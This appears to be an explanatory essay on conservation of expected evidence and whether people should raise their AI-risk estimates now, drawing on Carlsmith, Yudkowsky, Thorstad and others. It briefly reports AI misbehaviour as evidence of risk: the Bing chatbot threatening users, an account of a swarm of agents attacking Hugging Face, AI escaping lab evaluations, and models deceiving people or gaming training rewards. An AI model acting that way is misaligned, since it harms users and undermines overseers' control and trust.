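# Should you update now on AI risk if you expect to be convinced later, or if your estimates keep moving one way?

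## Expected changes of mind and what probability theory says about them

Some researchers think artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Others think this very unlikely. Many people on both sides state their opinion as a percentage, which changes over time. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) described the usual pattern, in which a company releases a new model, people try it, and many who had not been worried become much more worried.

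One common piece of advice is that anyone who expects future AI systems to worry them more should be more worried already. Another is that anyone whose estimate has risen repeatedly should work out where it is heading and move there at once. Both rely on the same theorem of probability, which people often misquote.

Take an imagined person, Ruth, who follows AI without working on it. A few years ago she thought there was a 2% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. Later she said 5%, and now she says 10%. She also expects the next big model to worry her more. One friend tells her that if she can already see the fright coming, she should have it now and raise her number today. This is the anticipation argument. Another friend has no view about the next model and looks only at the series 2, 5, 10. Ruth has at least doubled her estimate each time and has never lowered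 it, so why stop at 10%? She should project the series and move to its endpoint. This is the trend argument. (Where such a series ends is not obvious. Four more doublings would take her past 100%.)

The friends are reasoning from different premises. The anticipation argument applies to a man who expects to panic when he sees the next model, even if he has said 10% for a decade and has no trend to project. Ruth would still face the trend argument if she had no idea what the next model would be like.

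A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. *P(doom)* is a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though people often use the term for different events and deadlines. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5%, for instance, covers only catastrophes by 2070 from misaligned AI (roughly, systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend). Somebody with the same opinions who included deliberate misuse, or set no deadline, would give a higher number. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a median year, by which the forecaster thinks it as likely as not that AI will have reached that level. A person can have a short timeline and a low p(doom) if she thinks that very capable AI will come soon and turn out fine.

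To *update* is to change a credence on learning something. In the Bayesian account, the standard theory of how credences should respond to evidence, a person also has conditional credences, which are how likely she thinks one claim is, supposing another is true. When she learns that the second claim is true, and learns nothing else, her conditional credence becomes her credence in the first. People also change their credences after thinking longer or spotting a mistake, and the theory covers those changes much less neatly.

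### Conservation of expected evidence

Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. In Ruth's case H is "AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2100" and E is "the next big model is startlingly good", by some standard that she fixes in advance. Then:

P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not E)P(H|not E)

P(H) is Ruth's current credence in catastrophe. P(E) is her credence that the model will be startling and P(not E) is her credence that it won't be, so these two add up to 1. P(H|E), read as "the probability of H given E", is her credence in catastrophe supposing the model is startling, and P(H|not E) is her credence in catastrophe supposing it isn't.

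The proof splits catastrophe into two cases, one where the model was startling and one where it wasn't. The cases are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so P(H) is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of a startling model and catastrophe is the probability of a startling model times the probability of catastrophe given one, or P(E)P(H|E). The other case works the same way.

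The right-hand side is an average of the two credences Ruth might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by her probability of ending up with it. Her credence today must therefore equal that average. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) called this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay of that title. Mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. The same rule holds if the evidence could come out in ten ways instead of two, but the average then has ten terms.

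Suppose Ruth thinks it 80% likely that the next model will be startling. If it is, she will raise her estimate of AI risk to 12%. If it isn't, she will take that as a sign that progress is stalling and drop to 2%. The average is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%, her current estimate. She will probably be more worried after the release, but she has no reason to change her estimate today, because it already includes the possibility of a startling model, weighted by its probability, which is what *pricing in* means.

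If a dull model would instead leave her at 10%, the average is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 10% = 11.6%, which is inconsistent with her current estimate of 10%. She has to change at least one of her numbers, but the formula doesn't determine which. Perhaps she should be at 11.6% today. Perhaps a startling model shouldn't move her at all, because the case for doom never depended on it. Or perhaps she has forgotten to ask how far a dull model should reassure her, and it should lower her estimate to 2%.

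Yudkowsky uses the witch trials as an example of a flagrant breach of the rule. In 1631 Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, who had been confessor to many people condemned for witchcraft, described how their accusers reasoned. They took both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. But if both possible findings raise the probability of guilt, the average of the resulting probabilities is higher than the starting probability, which violates the equation. Ruth would make the same mistake if she took a startling model as evidence that danger was near and a dull one as evidence that the developers were hiding something.

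Every term in the equation is a credence that Ruth holds now. P(H|E) is the credence she now thinks would be right if the model proved startling. It matches what she will believe then only if she reacts as she now thinks she should. If she expects to panic or to dismiss the evidence, "I'll be at 30%" is a prediction about her psychology, and the theorem alone doesn't require her to adjust her current credence to reflect it.

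### The newspaper and the common misstatement

Carlsmith gives an example in which your credence will very probably rise, but its expected change is zero. You are 99% sure that Trump has won the election, and you are about to open the newspaper that will tell you for certain. You should be 99% confident that your credence will rise by one percentage point, to 100%, and 1% confident that it will fall by 99 points, to zero. The expected rise (0.99 × 1 point) and the expected fall (0.01 × 99 points) are both 0.99 of a point, so they cancel.

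So you can predict the direction in which your estimate will move and still have no reason to change it now. Moving to 100% before opening the paper would rule out the 1% chance that Trump lost, without any new information.

The same is true of a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Trump won, and the night before the news it is worth $99. Everybody knows it will very likely be worth $100 in the morning, but buying it brings no profit on average, because the 99% chance of gaining $1 is offset by a 1% chance of losing $99.

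The popular version of the rule is false as worded. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry last updated in March 2023, derives the formula correctly but ends with the advice that if you can anticipate updating in a particular direction, "you should just go ahead and update now". The newspaper reader is a counterexample. The entry's last line adds that once you know your destination you are already there, which is true enough but doesn't apply to her, because she knows only which of two destinations is more likely.

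Stated correctly, the rule is that if the probability-weighted average of your possible revisions, up and down, is not zero, then your present credences are inconsistent and you should change at least one of them now. The popular version does hold in the special case where you are sure you won't revise downwards and think you may revise upwards, because there are no possible falls to balance the rises. Most people who say they expect to become more worried about AI probably mean something weaker, that they think it likely.

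For timelines, the rule applies to probabilities and means but not to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some AI capability will arrive in 2035 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2060. Her median year is 2035. Tomorrow she will learn which year is right, so her median will either stay at 2035 or move to 2060. The average of her possible future medians, weighted by their probabilities, is 2045. That is ten years later than her median today, yet she has made no mistake. Her mean year, which is 2045 today, and her probability of arrival by any given date must stay the same on average.

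### How the dispute developed

Yudkowsky published his essay on 13 August 2007, according to LessWrong's later rerun of it. He wrote that you must expect, on average, to end up exactly as confident as you began, though the "on average" was later dropped. A high chance of weak evidence one way must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence the other way, so the rule allows you to expect that your confidence will probably shift slightly in a particular direction.

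The dispute over predictable revisions intensified in the spring of 2022, after the forecast for weak artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, moved several years closer. Yudkowsky was scornful. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong post that criticised him for mocking forecasters while publishing no comparable forecasts of his own, quotes his remarks. He wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends his life watching others update slowly in directions that he jumped to six years earlier, so that his own remaining life can be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also complained that people had waited for an obvious whack on the head that would predictably arrive.

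The first claim here is that the forecasters already had enough evidence to expect the AI progress that surprised them. That may well be right, but no theorem settles it. The second is about rational belief in general, that a sane person's credences wander with no predictable direction. Taken literally, this is too strong. In a simple random walk, each step is as likely to go up as down, whereas the theorem requires only that the expected change at each step is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this weaker property a martingale. Carlsmith later complained about a "prominent doomer" who says that sane people don't update predictably and leaves out the words "in expectation", though Carlsmith says this person definitely knows better.

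Gregory Lewis answered the general claim in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, which he put on his own site in December 2023, he noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had also wondered why good forecasts so often drift one way. Lewis replied that well-calibrated forecasters should often expect such drifts.

The trend argument got its slogan from Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate and entrepreneur, who told people on Twitter to "just update all the way, bro". Carlsmith quoted him in May 2023. A LessWrong post, *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, criticizes the slogan and traces it to a misreading of conservation of expected evidence. The post calls the misreading understandable, because the principle sounds like advice to extrapolate the trend in your beliefs and jump to the end. The post mainly warns against forcing the advice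 on people whose reasoning one hasn't seen, and doesn't reject it in every case.

In his essay, which followed on 8 May 2023, Carlsmith sides with neither camp. He corrects the misstatement with the newspaper example, and he imagines somebody who has watched Trump climb in the polls, has reached 95%, and, after reading Leahy's tweet, mistakenly goes to 100% to avoid updating predictably later. But he also thinks that many people who are calm about AI, at times including himself, have credences that really don't balance, and that they should be more worried now.

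## The case for updating now on capabilities you expect to see

You can try the anticipation argument on yourself by putting your own numbers into the formula for conservation of expected evidence. For something you might see in the next few years, such as a much more capable AI model, you can estimate how likely you are to see it, and what your p(doom) would be if you did and if you didn't. You can then compare the weighted average of those two p(doom)s with the one you've been giving people.

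There isn't much to dispute in the arithmetic. The disputes are about the inputs.

### The GPT-6 calculation

Carlsmith works through an example about GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a name for some future OpenAI model. You are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, you'll put the probability of doom at 50%. If it isn't, you'll put it at 10%. (Doom here means existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and the example sets no deadline.) So your credence today should be:

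0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 40% + 2% = 42%

Carlsmith thinks it's easy to hold the first three numbers and still give a much lower answer. For example, a man who isn't frightened at the moment might go with his gut and say 10%, without asking himself what he would think if GPT-6 were scary smart. His answer would then leave out the case he considers most likely.

A more careful man splits the question into two cases, but half-heartedly. He reasons that a scary smart GPT-6 would mean powerful AI is coming sooner, which is somewhat bad, so he writes down 20% for that case and 10% for the other. His answer is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. The sum is correct, but if he actually sees a scary smart GPT-6, his credence will be 50%, not the 20% he planned on.

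Carlsmith uses a bet to show what's wrong with this. Suppose a bookmaker asks the careful man to agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, he will sell her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if doom occurs. He thinks doom would be 20% likely in that case, which would make the ticket worth $20, so he agrees and expects a $10 profit. Then GPT-6 comes out scary smart, his probability of doom rises to 50%, and he has to sell for $30 a ticket that he now values at $50.

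Carlsmith's story ends there, but two more trades make the loss certain. After the release, the bookmaker offers to sell the ticket back for $45. The man is now at 50%, so he considers this a bargain and buys it, which leaves him $15 down with no ticket outstanding. So far he loses only if GPT-6 is scary smart. To make him lose in the other case too, the bookmaker also offers him a side bet today, in which he wins $3 if GPT-6 is scary smart and loses $12 if it isn't. At 80% he considers this fair, since 0.8 × $3 equals 0.2 × $12. He now loses exactly $12 whether or not GPT-6 is scary smart and whether or not doom follows, though he was happy with each trade when he made it. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

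Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out after human extinction, a problem Carlsmith sets aside. The bookmaker also has to know in advance that the man will get scared. But the bet does identify the problem, which is that the credence he now gives to extinction in the scary case differs from the one he will have when that case arrives. It doesn't show which of the two is wrong, because he could protect his money equally well by staying at 20% when GPT-6 comes out.

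If he decides that 50% would be the right reaction, he should move to 42% today. Moving to 50% would treat an 80% chance as a certainty and ignore the one-in-five chance that he ends up reassured. From 42%, like the newspaper reader, he will probably rise a little (by eight points) when GPT-6 arrives, but he may fall a lot (by 32). Summarising the anticipation argument as "be as scared now as you'll be then" leaves out the chance of reassurance, which matters more when the expected evidence is less likely. If he gave a scary smart GPT-6 only a 30% chance, the same two reactions would put him at 22%.

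### Carlsmith's own estimate

Carlsmith says he has made this kind of mistake himself, in the report where he first published a number. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for doom by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them (65%).
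2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power, and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
5. This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
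6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He agreed the risk was at least 5% but thought the estimate was much too low.

Soon after publishing, Carlsmith came to think so too, by imagining the systems in the first premise. He had given them a 65% chance of existing. If the overall risk was 5%, the risk given that they existed was 5% divided by 65%, or a little under 8%. His estimate implied that he would look at machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, perhaps billions of them, and feel about 92% sure, on average, that humanity would be all right. He actually expected to be very scared, and certainly "more than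 8% scared".

In May 2022 he added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%. If he had only become certain that the systems would arrive by 2070, his estimate would have risen from 5% to just under 8%, so he must have come to think the systems themselves were more dangerous than he had said. If he kept his 65% probability that they would arrive by then, his new figure implies a risk of at least 15% if they exist. Underestimating AI progress therefore doesn't explain the change by itself, and his essay says that the recent language models weren't very surprising given his explicit beliefs.

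I don't think his revision shows that the higher number was right, and he doesn't claim to know quite what caused the change. He notes that in 2021 he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would more than double. He says he may then have got strong enough evidence to justify the change, or he may just have been wrong before.

Carlsmith's more recent statements are vaguer. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he had written the report, for the AI company Anthropic. In a post about the move, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. That estimate could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and it covers more than his 2021 figure did because it has no deadline and isn't restricted to misaligned AI. He also said that working out the most promising plan he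 knows for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic. If so, some of his worry came from examining a plan in detail, a source of worry that no list of future models would have included.

### How much more worried can you expect to become?

The same theorem limits how likely you can think it is that you'll become much more worried later. Carlsmith's rule is that you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance of your credence growing by a factor of x. If your credence is 1% now, you should give at most a 50% chance to it ever reaching 2%, and 10% to it ever reaching 10%.

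He doesn't prove it, but the proof is short. Ruth is at 10%, and she wonders how likely she is to be at 50% or higher on New Year's Day 2030. Call that probability q. Her credence on that day has to average out at 10%, or she would be breaking conservation of expected evidence. The futures in which she is at 50% or higher contribute at least q × 50% to the average. The other futures can't contribute less than zero, because a credence can't be negative. So q × 50% is at most 10%, and q is at most 20%. With p for today's credence, the general version is:

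p ≥ q × xp, so q ≤ 1/x

This is called Markov's inequality, and it covers a single date that Ruth picks in advance. The same 20% limit applies to the chance that she *ever* reaches 50%, even though that chance is larger than the chance that she is there on a given day, because she might reach 50% in 2028 and have calmed down again by 2030. To see why, imagine that Ruth stops following the news the first time she reaches 50% and keeps that credence from then on. Her expected change from that moment was zero anyway, so stopping doesn't alter the average, and her final credence still averages 10%. The same calculation then gives 20%. This stronger result is called Ville's inequality.

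More intuitively, if Ruth's credences are well calibrated, at least half of the futures in which she reaches 50% will end in catastrophe. If she thought she had a 40% chance of reaching 50%, she would have to expect catastrophe in at least 20% of all futures, which is twice what she says she believes.

She can reach the limit only if her credence falls to zero in every other case. In the GPT-6 example, a person at 42% could give at most an 84% chance to reaching 50%. The actual figure is 80%, because the reassuring case leaves him at 10% rather than zero. The man who said 10% gives an 80% chance to reaching 50%, but he can consistently give it at most 20%.

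For evidence you already expect, a more useful version is that P(H|E) can't be more than P(H)/P(E), because P(H) is at least P(E)P(H|E). Seeing something you thought 80% likely can raise your credence in H by at most a quarter of its current value, and seeing something you thought 50% likely can at most double it.

Carlsmith noticed that his gut reaction broke this rule on a different subject. In April 2023, the paper *Generative Agents* described 25 AI characters living in a simulated town, where they hosted a Valentine's Day party. When he looked at the picture, he felt more inclined to think that he lives in a computer simulation himself. But a year earlier, he would have said he was very likely to see something like this one day. A friend had told him so months before, and he had agreed. If he had been 90% sure of seeing it, then seeing it should have raised his credence in living in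 a simulation by at most about a ninth of its earlier value.

Even evidence you think is unlikely limits how low your current estimate can be. In the Future of Life Institute's June 2023 podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith imagined a sceptic wondering whether GPT-7 will solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famously hard open questions in mathematics. Suppose the sceptic gives this a one in 1,000 chance and says that seeing it would raise his probability of doom to 1%. That possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to his current probability of doom, so he can't consistently put it at one in a million.

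### Very low and very high estimates

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*, also reviewed the 2021 report. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.00002%, or one in five million.

Carlsmith uses Thorstad's number, a 0.00002% chance of doom, to show how unlikely anyone who holds it should think they are to become much more worried later. Reaching 0.2% would be a ten-thousandfold rise, so they should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that puts doom that high. Suppose someone who accepts the number tries GPT-6 and starts to feel, as Carlsmith puts it, "at-least-1-percent-y". If the model's quality changed his mind, he should have thought beforehand that there was less than one chance in 50,000 of a model that good. If he had thought such a model more likely than not, seeing it should at most double his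 credence, to 0.00004%.

I think this argument works better against someone who casually endorses Thorstad's number than against Thorstad himself. He gave 75% to the premise that the relevant AI systems will be feasible by 2070, which is higher than Carlsmith's own 65%. His number is tiny because of other premises, including the 0.1% he gave to the claim that systems which don't seek power will be much harder to build, and the 0.5% he gave to the claim that the damage will grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. If the systems arrive and he learns nothing else, his estimate should rise from about 0.00002% to about 0.00003%. So he can see all the progress he expects, stay about as worried as he is now, and still be consistent.

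The limit makes his two very small numbers harder to defend. Suppose that evidence one day brought each of them up to 10%, with his other probabilities unchanged. He would still think both claims probably false, and his p(doom) would be only 0.04%. But that is two thousand times his original figure, so he has to be at least 99.95% sure that his estimate will never rise that far. I find it hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a field this young, though a reader who finds the claims as silly as Thorstad seems to may disagree.

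Thorstad could also avoid the inconsistency by declining to have a credence about AI risk. According to Carlsmith, he now considers the figure of one in five million "too generous" and isn't convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. Carlsmith suspects that this doubt about method is the bigger disagreement. If Thorstad does decline to have a credence, though, he can't offer one in five million as a reason for staying calm.

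Another of Carlsmith's sceptics keeps his p(doom) below one in a thousand because the argument hasn't been through proper peer review. He wants to see a paper in *Nature*. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, or something equivalent, in the next ten years, and that it would raise his p(doom) above 1%. That possibility alone contributes more than 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand, so his current estimate is too low. The error is small on these figures, and he could fix it by deciding that the paper would persuade him slightly less. But if the paper would raise his estimate to 20%, he should be at 2% or more today.

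He might reply that he is following a rule about what a responsible person should assert before experts have checked it. That seems a good rule for some purposes. But then "less than one in a thousand" isn't his credence, and he shouldn't bet or plan as though it were.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom thinks there is a 0.01% chance of avoiding it. Dropping to 99% would make that chance a hundred times larger, so they can give at most a 1% chance to ever becoming at least that hopeful. Carlsmith asks whether such a person really thinks this change of mind is so unlikely.

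### What the argument assumes

The case for updating now assumes that your later credence would be reasonable and not just panic. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, and says he tends to trust his future self, who will have more data.

The phrase "scary smart" makes the problem easy to miss. If it just means "smart enough to scare Ruth", then she will be scared by definition when she sees it, and her 80% is a prediction about her own mood. She would do better to describe what the model can do, such as a month of a programmer's work without supervision, and then ask how worried that ought to make her.

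The number she writes down should also average over everything else that might be true by then. Developers may have learned a lot about controlling such models, or nothing. Carlsmith gives the example of someone whose probability of doom given a scary smart GPT-6 averages 10%, but who has a 5% chance of jumping to 99% on seeing it and a 5% chance of dropping to nearly zero. (In the other 90% of cases, the probability would have to average a bit under 6%.) If she pictured only the worst of these releases and copied down her reaction, her number would be far too high.

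Carlsmith's main remedy for half-hearted estimates is to imagine the future more vividly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he recommended being deliberately concrete, perhaps even unrealistically so, to engage the gut. He admitted that any particular future described in detail is very unlikely to happen. He didn't discuss the possibility that the scenes people find easiest to picture may also be the most frightening, which seems to me a real difficulty for his remedy. The obvious fix is to imagine several model releases, including some boring ones, and average over them.

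The argument is also much weaker when the evidence is a surprise. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is a first-person account by someone at an AI safety organisation who had put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a lab evaluation. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds.

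A rise like that can be consistent. Suppose the writer had given such an incident a 5% chance, and it would have justified going to 60%. It would then account for only three percentage points of the earlier estimate (5% of 60%), which fits easily within 5 to 15%. The complaint about predictable updating applies to people who expected the incident and were shaken anyway. This seems partly true of the writer, who says that much of it had been obvious to many people in AI safety and attributes the change to the incident's vividness.

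Finally, a reader might be 90% sure that the next few years will bring startling models, but think the rest of the case for doom is weak. Suppose he would put doom at 1% if the models arrived and 0.5% if they didn't. His estimate today should then be 0.95%, and the anticipation argument gives him no reason to change it, because it already includes how good he expects the models to be. The argument does constrain his later estimates. If the models arrive and he moves to 10%, either he has learned something besides how capable they are, or his earlier numbers didn't reflect what he believed.

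The interviewer raised something like this reader's objection with Carlsmith, asking why an impressive chatbot should make anyone think AI is more dangerous. Carlsmith answered that more capability includes more capability to do harm, and that the worry is about systems too capable for humans to stop if they pursue the wrong aims. He allowed that good news about safety and control could outweigh this, but he didn't think people were seeing such news. I think his answer shows that this kind of doom requires capability, but not how much risk remains once the capability is there, which is what the reader disputes. In Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, certainty that AI would become capable enough would have added less than three percentage points to the risk.

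The interviewer also asked whether a long run of capable models without a disaster was reassuring. Carlsmith thought it was not much evidence, because the worry had always been about systems beyond some threshold that these models hadn't reached. That may be right, but it also limits how much weight he can give to bad news from the same models. He counted the early Bing chatbot, which had threatened its users, as some evidence of danger. If threats from a weak model are evidence of danger, their absence must be at least slight evidence of safety. Carlsmith accepts this principle, and in his essay he criticises a worrier he overheard in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort.

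So the sceptical reader should redo the calculation with evidence that bears on the parts he doubts. Carlsmith lists things that might comfort a sceptic, including progress in reading what goes on inside models, and no signs of models deceiving people or gaming the measures that their training rewards. If the reader expects to see those, he can expect to become calmer, and his low estimate is consistent with that. But suppose he sees a 30% chance of a run of serious deceptions that would raise his estimate to 10%. Then he should be at 3% or more today, even though his view of AI progress hasn't changed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote after joining Anthropic, Carlsmith suggests that people who dismiss the risk ask what would change their minds, and they should also ask how likely they are to see it.

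## The case for projecting your own trend

To make the trend argument, Ruth needs only her past estimates and some reason to think that each one was lower than her evidence supported at the time. Without that reason, her estimates may have risen just because she kept learning things. Unlike the anticipation argument, the trend argument doesn't require her to picture the next model or guess how she would react to it.

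Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the complaint on 18 April 2022, after the Metaculus forecast had moved about five years closer. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes him calling the direction of other people's updates "excruciatingly predictable" and asking whether Metaculus would do better to predict what its own forecast would be three years later.

That is a good question to ask about any probability. Ruth can ask herself what she'll be saying in three years, averaged over all the ways things might go. If the honest answer is 25% and she is saying 10% now, she is breaking conservation of expected evidence, and she has found that out without thinking about AI at all. (Metaculus was reporting a median date, which the rule doesn't cover, so the question should really have been about its probability of arrival by some fixed year.)

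Yudkowsky said he had made the jump six years earlier. Zack M. Davis, replying to the post, took this to mean 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion. In Davis's reading, Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, works, while the Metaculus forecasters made "the same" update only after seeing several impressive models in the spring of 2022.

Yudkowsky had long given similar advice about private beliefs. He told people to follow the evidence without favoring any direction, and not to fight a "rearguard retreat" against it. *The final book of rationality* (2018), a blog summary of his writings, applies the lesson to his own youth. By 2001 he had given up the idea that AI couldn't be dangerous, but he still wanted to press ahead with the coding. According to the summary, he was making "slow little shifts in opinion" when he needed to admit one huge mistake.

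This older advice is weaker than the trend argument. Someone who moves with the evidence, like a leaf in the wind, stops when the evidence stops coming. Someone who admits a huge mistake still has to work out what to believe next, and that may not be further in the same direction. Connor Leahy's slogan, "just update all the way, bro", is advice to keep going, but it doesn't specify where to stop.

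Carlsmith warns against taking the slogan literally but accepts a milder version of the idea behind it. He thinks people who consider doom unlikely should generally expect to grow less worried as the evidence comes in, so growing steadily more worried is a red flag. He allows exceptions, and a red flag is only a reason to look for a mistake.

The complaint about predictable error continued into December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, charged that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had held timelines that were too long and probabilities of ruin that were too low, and that these views had controlled funding. His main example on timelines was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, whose median estimate was about 30 years away. He asked whether anyone who dissented "in the correct direction" before ChatGPT's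 release had held real power over the money.

Some replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suggest that not everyone came slowly to short timelines. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had a median timeline of 15 years in 2017. That same year, eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, drew their timelines without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These forecasts don't settle who controlled the funding, which was what Yudkowsky wanted to know. But most of these people already had medians in the 2030s or earlier, so they didn't have to move their estimates down from 2050. A community's best-known forecasts can trend because different people's forecasts become well known, and then there may be no individual whose trend you could project.

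### How far is "all the way"?

The trend argument works if the person is a sluggish updater of a particular kind. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that supports a 40% chance of some event, but she starts at 10%. Each time she reconsiders, she covers a third of the remaining distance and stops. Perhaps a bigger jump would be embarrassing. (Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, status and loyalty to one's tribe do more to slow people down than respect for their own past estimates.)

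At the start she is 30 points short, so she moves 10 points, to 20%. Now she is 20 points short and moves 6.7, to 26.7%. Then she moves 4.4, to 31.1%. She has received no new evidence at any stage and is still reacting to what she knew at the beginning.

An outsider who sees only 10%, 20%, 26.7% and 31.1% can recover the 40%. Each step is two thirds of the one before, so the steps still to come are 4.4 × 2/3, then two thirds of that, and so on. They add up to twice the last step, or 8.9 points, and 31.1 + 8.9 = 40. In general, if each step is r times the one before, with r between 0 and 1:

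endpoint = latest credence + latest step × r/(1 − r)

This forecaster is violating conservation of expected evidence. If she knows her own habit, then at 31.1% she expects to say about 34% next time, even if she learns nothing in between. She will keep expecting to raise her estimate until it reaches 40%, so under the theorem she should move to 40% now.

However, the endpoint depends heavily on r. If the last step is still 4.4 points but each step is 0.8 times the one before, the remaining distance is four times the last step, so the endpoint is about 49%. With a ratio of 0.9, the remaining distance is nine times the last step and the endpoint is 71%. If the steps don't shrink at all, there is no endpoint, and the sixteenth further revision takes her past 100%.

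People also round their credences, which can hide the pattern. If the same forecaster rounds to the nearest five points, she reports 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The last two steps are equal, so projecting from them gives a straight line.

Ruth's own series is a worse fit, because measured in percentage points it doesn't match the model at all. Someone who repeatedly closes a fixed share of the distance to a fixed target takes smaller and smaller steps, but Ruth went from 2% to 5% to 10%, a step of three points followed by one of five.

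Her friend could instead use odds, as Bayesians often do because evidence multiplies them. Ruth's credences correspond to odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 19 and 1 to 9, so her odds first grew by a factor of 2.6 and then by a factor of 2.1. Taking logarithms turns these factors into steps, and the second step is about 79% as long as the first. The steps now shrink, and applying the formula to the logarithms gives an endpoint of about 64%.

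The result changes drastically if Ruth's latest figure moves by one percentage point. If she had said 9% instead of 10%, the same method would give 26%, and if she had said 11%, it would give 99.7%. Ruth almost certainly can't tell which of these three figures is right for her, yet her friend's method goes from predicting probable survival to predicting near-certain doom across that range.

The calculation also assumes that the right estimate stayed the same while Ruth's rose. It presumably didn't, because new models kept coming out, and some of her increase may have been a correct response to them. Projecting that part forward would mean updating on evidence she doesn't have yet.

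Updating "all the way" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the error being corrected. The person has to know roughly what share of the gap she closes with each update, on what scale she closes it, and how much of the run came from updating too slowly. She can't work all of that out from three or four estimates on one question.

### Is a steady run evidence of sluggishness?

Even if the endpoint is uncertain, a steady run of updates in one direction might show that something is wrong. Gregory Lewis argued that well-calibrated forecasters often drift in one direction, so the drift is an unreliable sign of irrationality. One commenter accepted the mathematics but thought Lewis had gone too far in favour of Yudkowsky's critics. The drift can still be some evidence of irrationality, even if it is unreliable.

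The commenter considered whether people on Metaculus update correctly or sluggishly. Steady drift can happen either way, but it should be more common among sluggish updaters. The commenter guessed that the drift on Metaculus was perhaps twice as likely if people there update sluggishly, and admitted making up that figure.

Suppose you began with even odds between the two hypotheses. Multiplying 1 to 1 by the ratio of 2 to 1 gives odds of 2 to 1 for sluggishness, or a probability of 67%. If you had begun by giving sluggishness a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, you would end at 2 to 4, or 33%. Neither result shows that these people are sluggish, but you'd be wrong to ignore the drift.

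The argument depends on that starting probability as much as on the ratio. The commenter thought it should be fairly high, because sluggish updating seemed to be common in forecasting and was personally hard to avoid, even with effort. Researchers can test this by measuring how people forecast. The ratio will also vary with the question. On some questions a perfectly good forecaster would drift most of the time, so a drift there is very weak evidence of sluggish updating.

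The commenter's 2 to 1 ratio was for the whole observed pattern, so it would be a mistake for someone who has revised upwards five times to multiply by two five times and get odds of 32 to 1. The steps aren't separate tests, because an innocent explanation for the first four would probably explain the fifth as well. Steady runs on several unrelated questions would be much better evidence.

The same numbers show how far the trend argument should move somebody who accepts them. Go back to the forecaster at 31.1%, and suppose she is now unsure whether she is sluggish. If she is, her evidence supports 40%. If she isn't, it supports the 31.1% she already gives. With a 67% chance of sluggishness, the average is:

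0.67 × 40% + 0.33 × 31.1% = about 37%

With a 33% chance, it is about 34%. She should move up in both cases, but not all the way to the endpoint, because the endpoint is right only if the diagnosis is. This calculation assumes the 40% is known, which favors the trend argument. If she were also unsure about the ratio between her steps, she would have to average over several endpoints, some much higher and some lower.

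### Who gets credit for seeing it coming?

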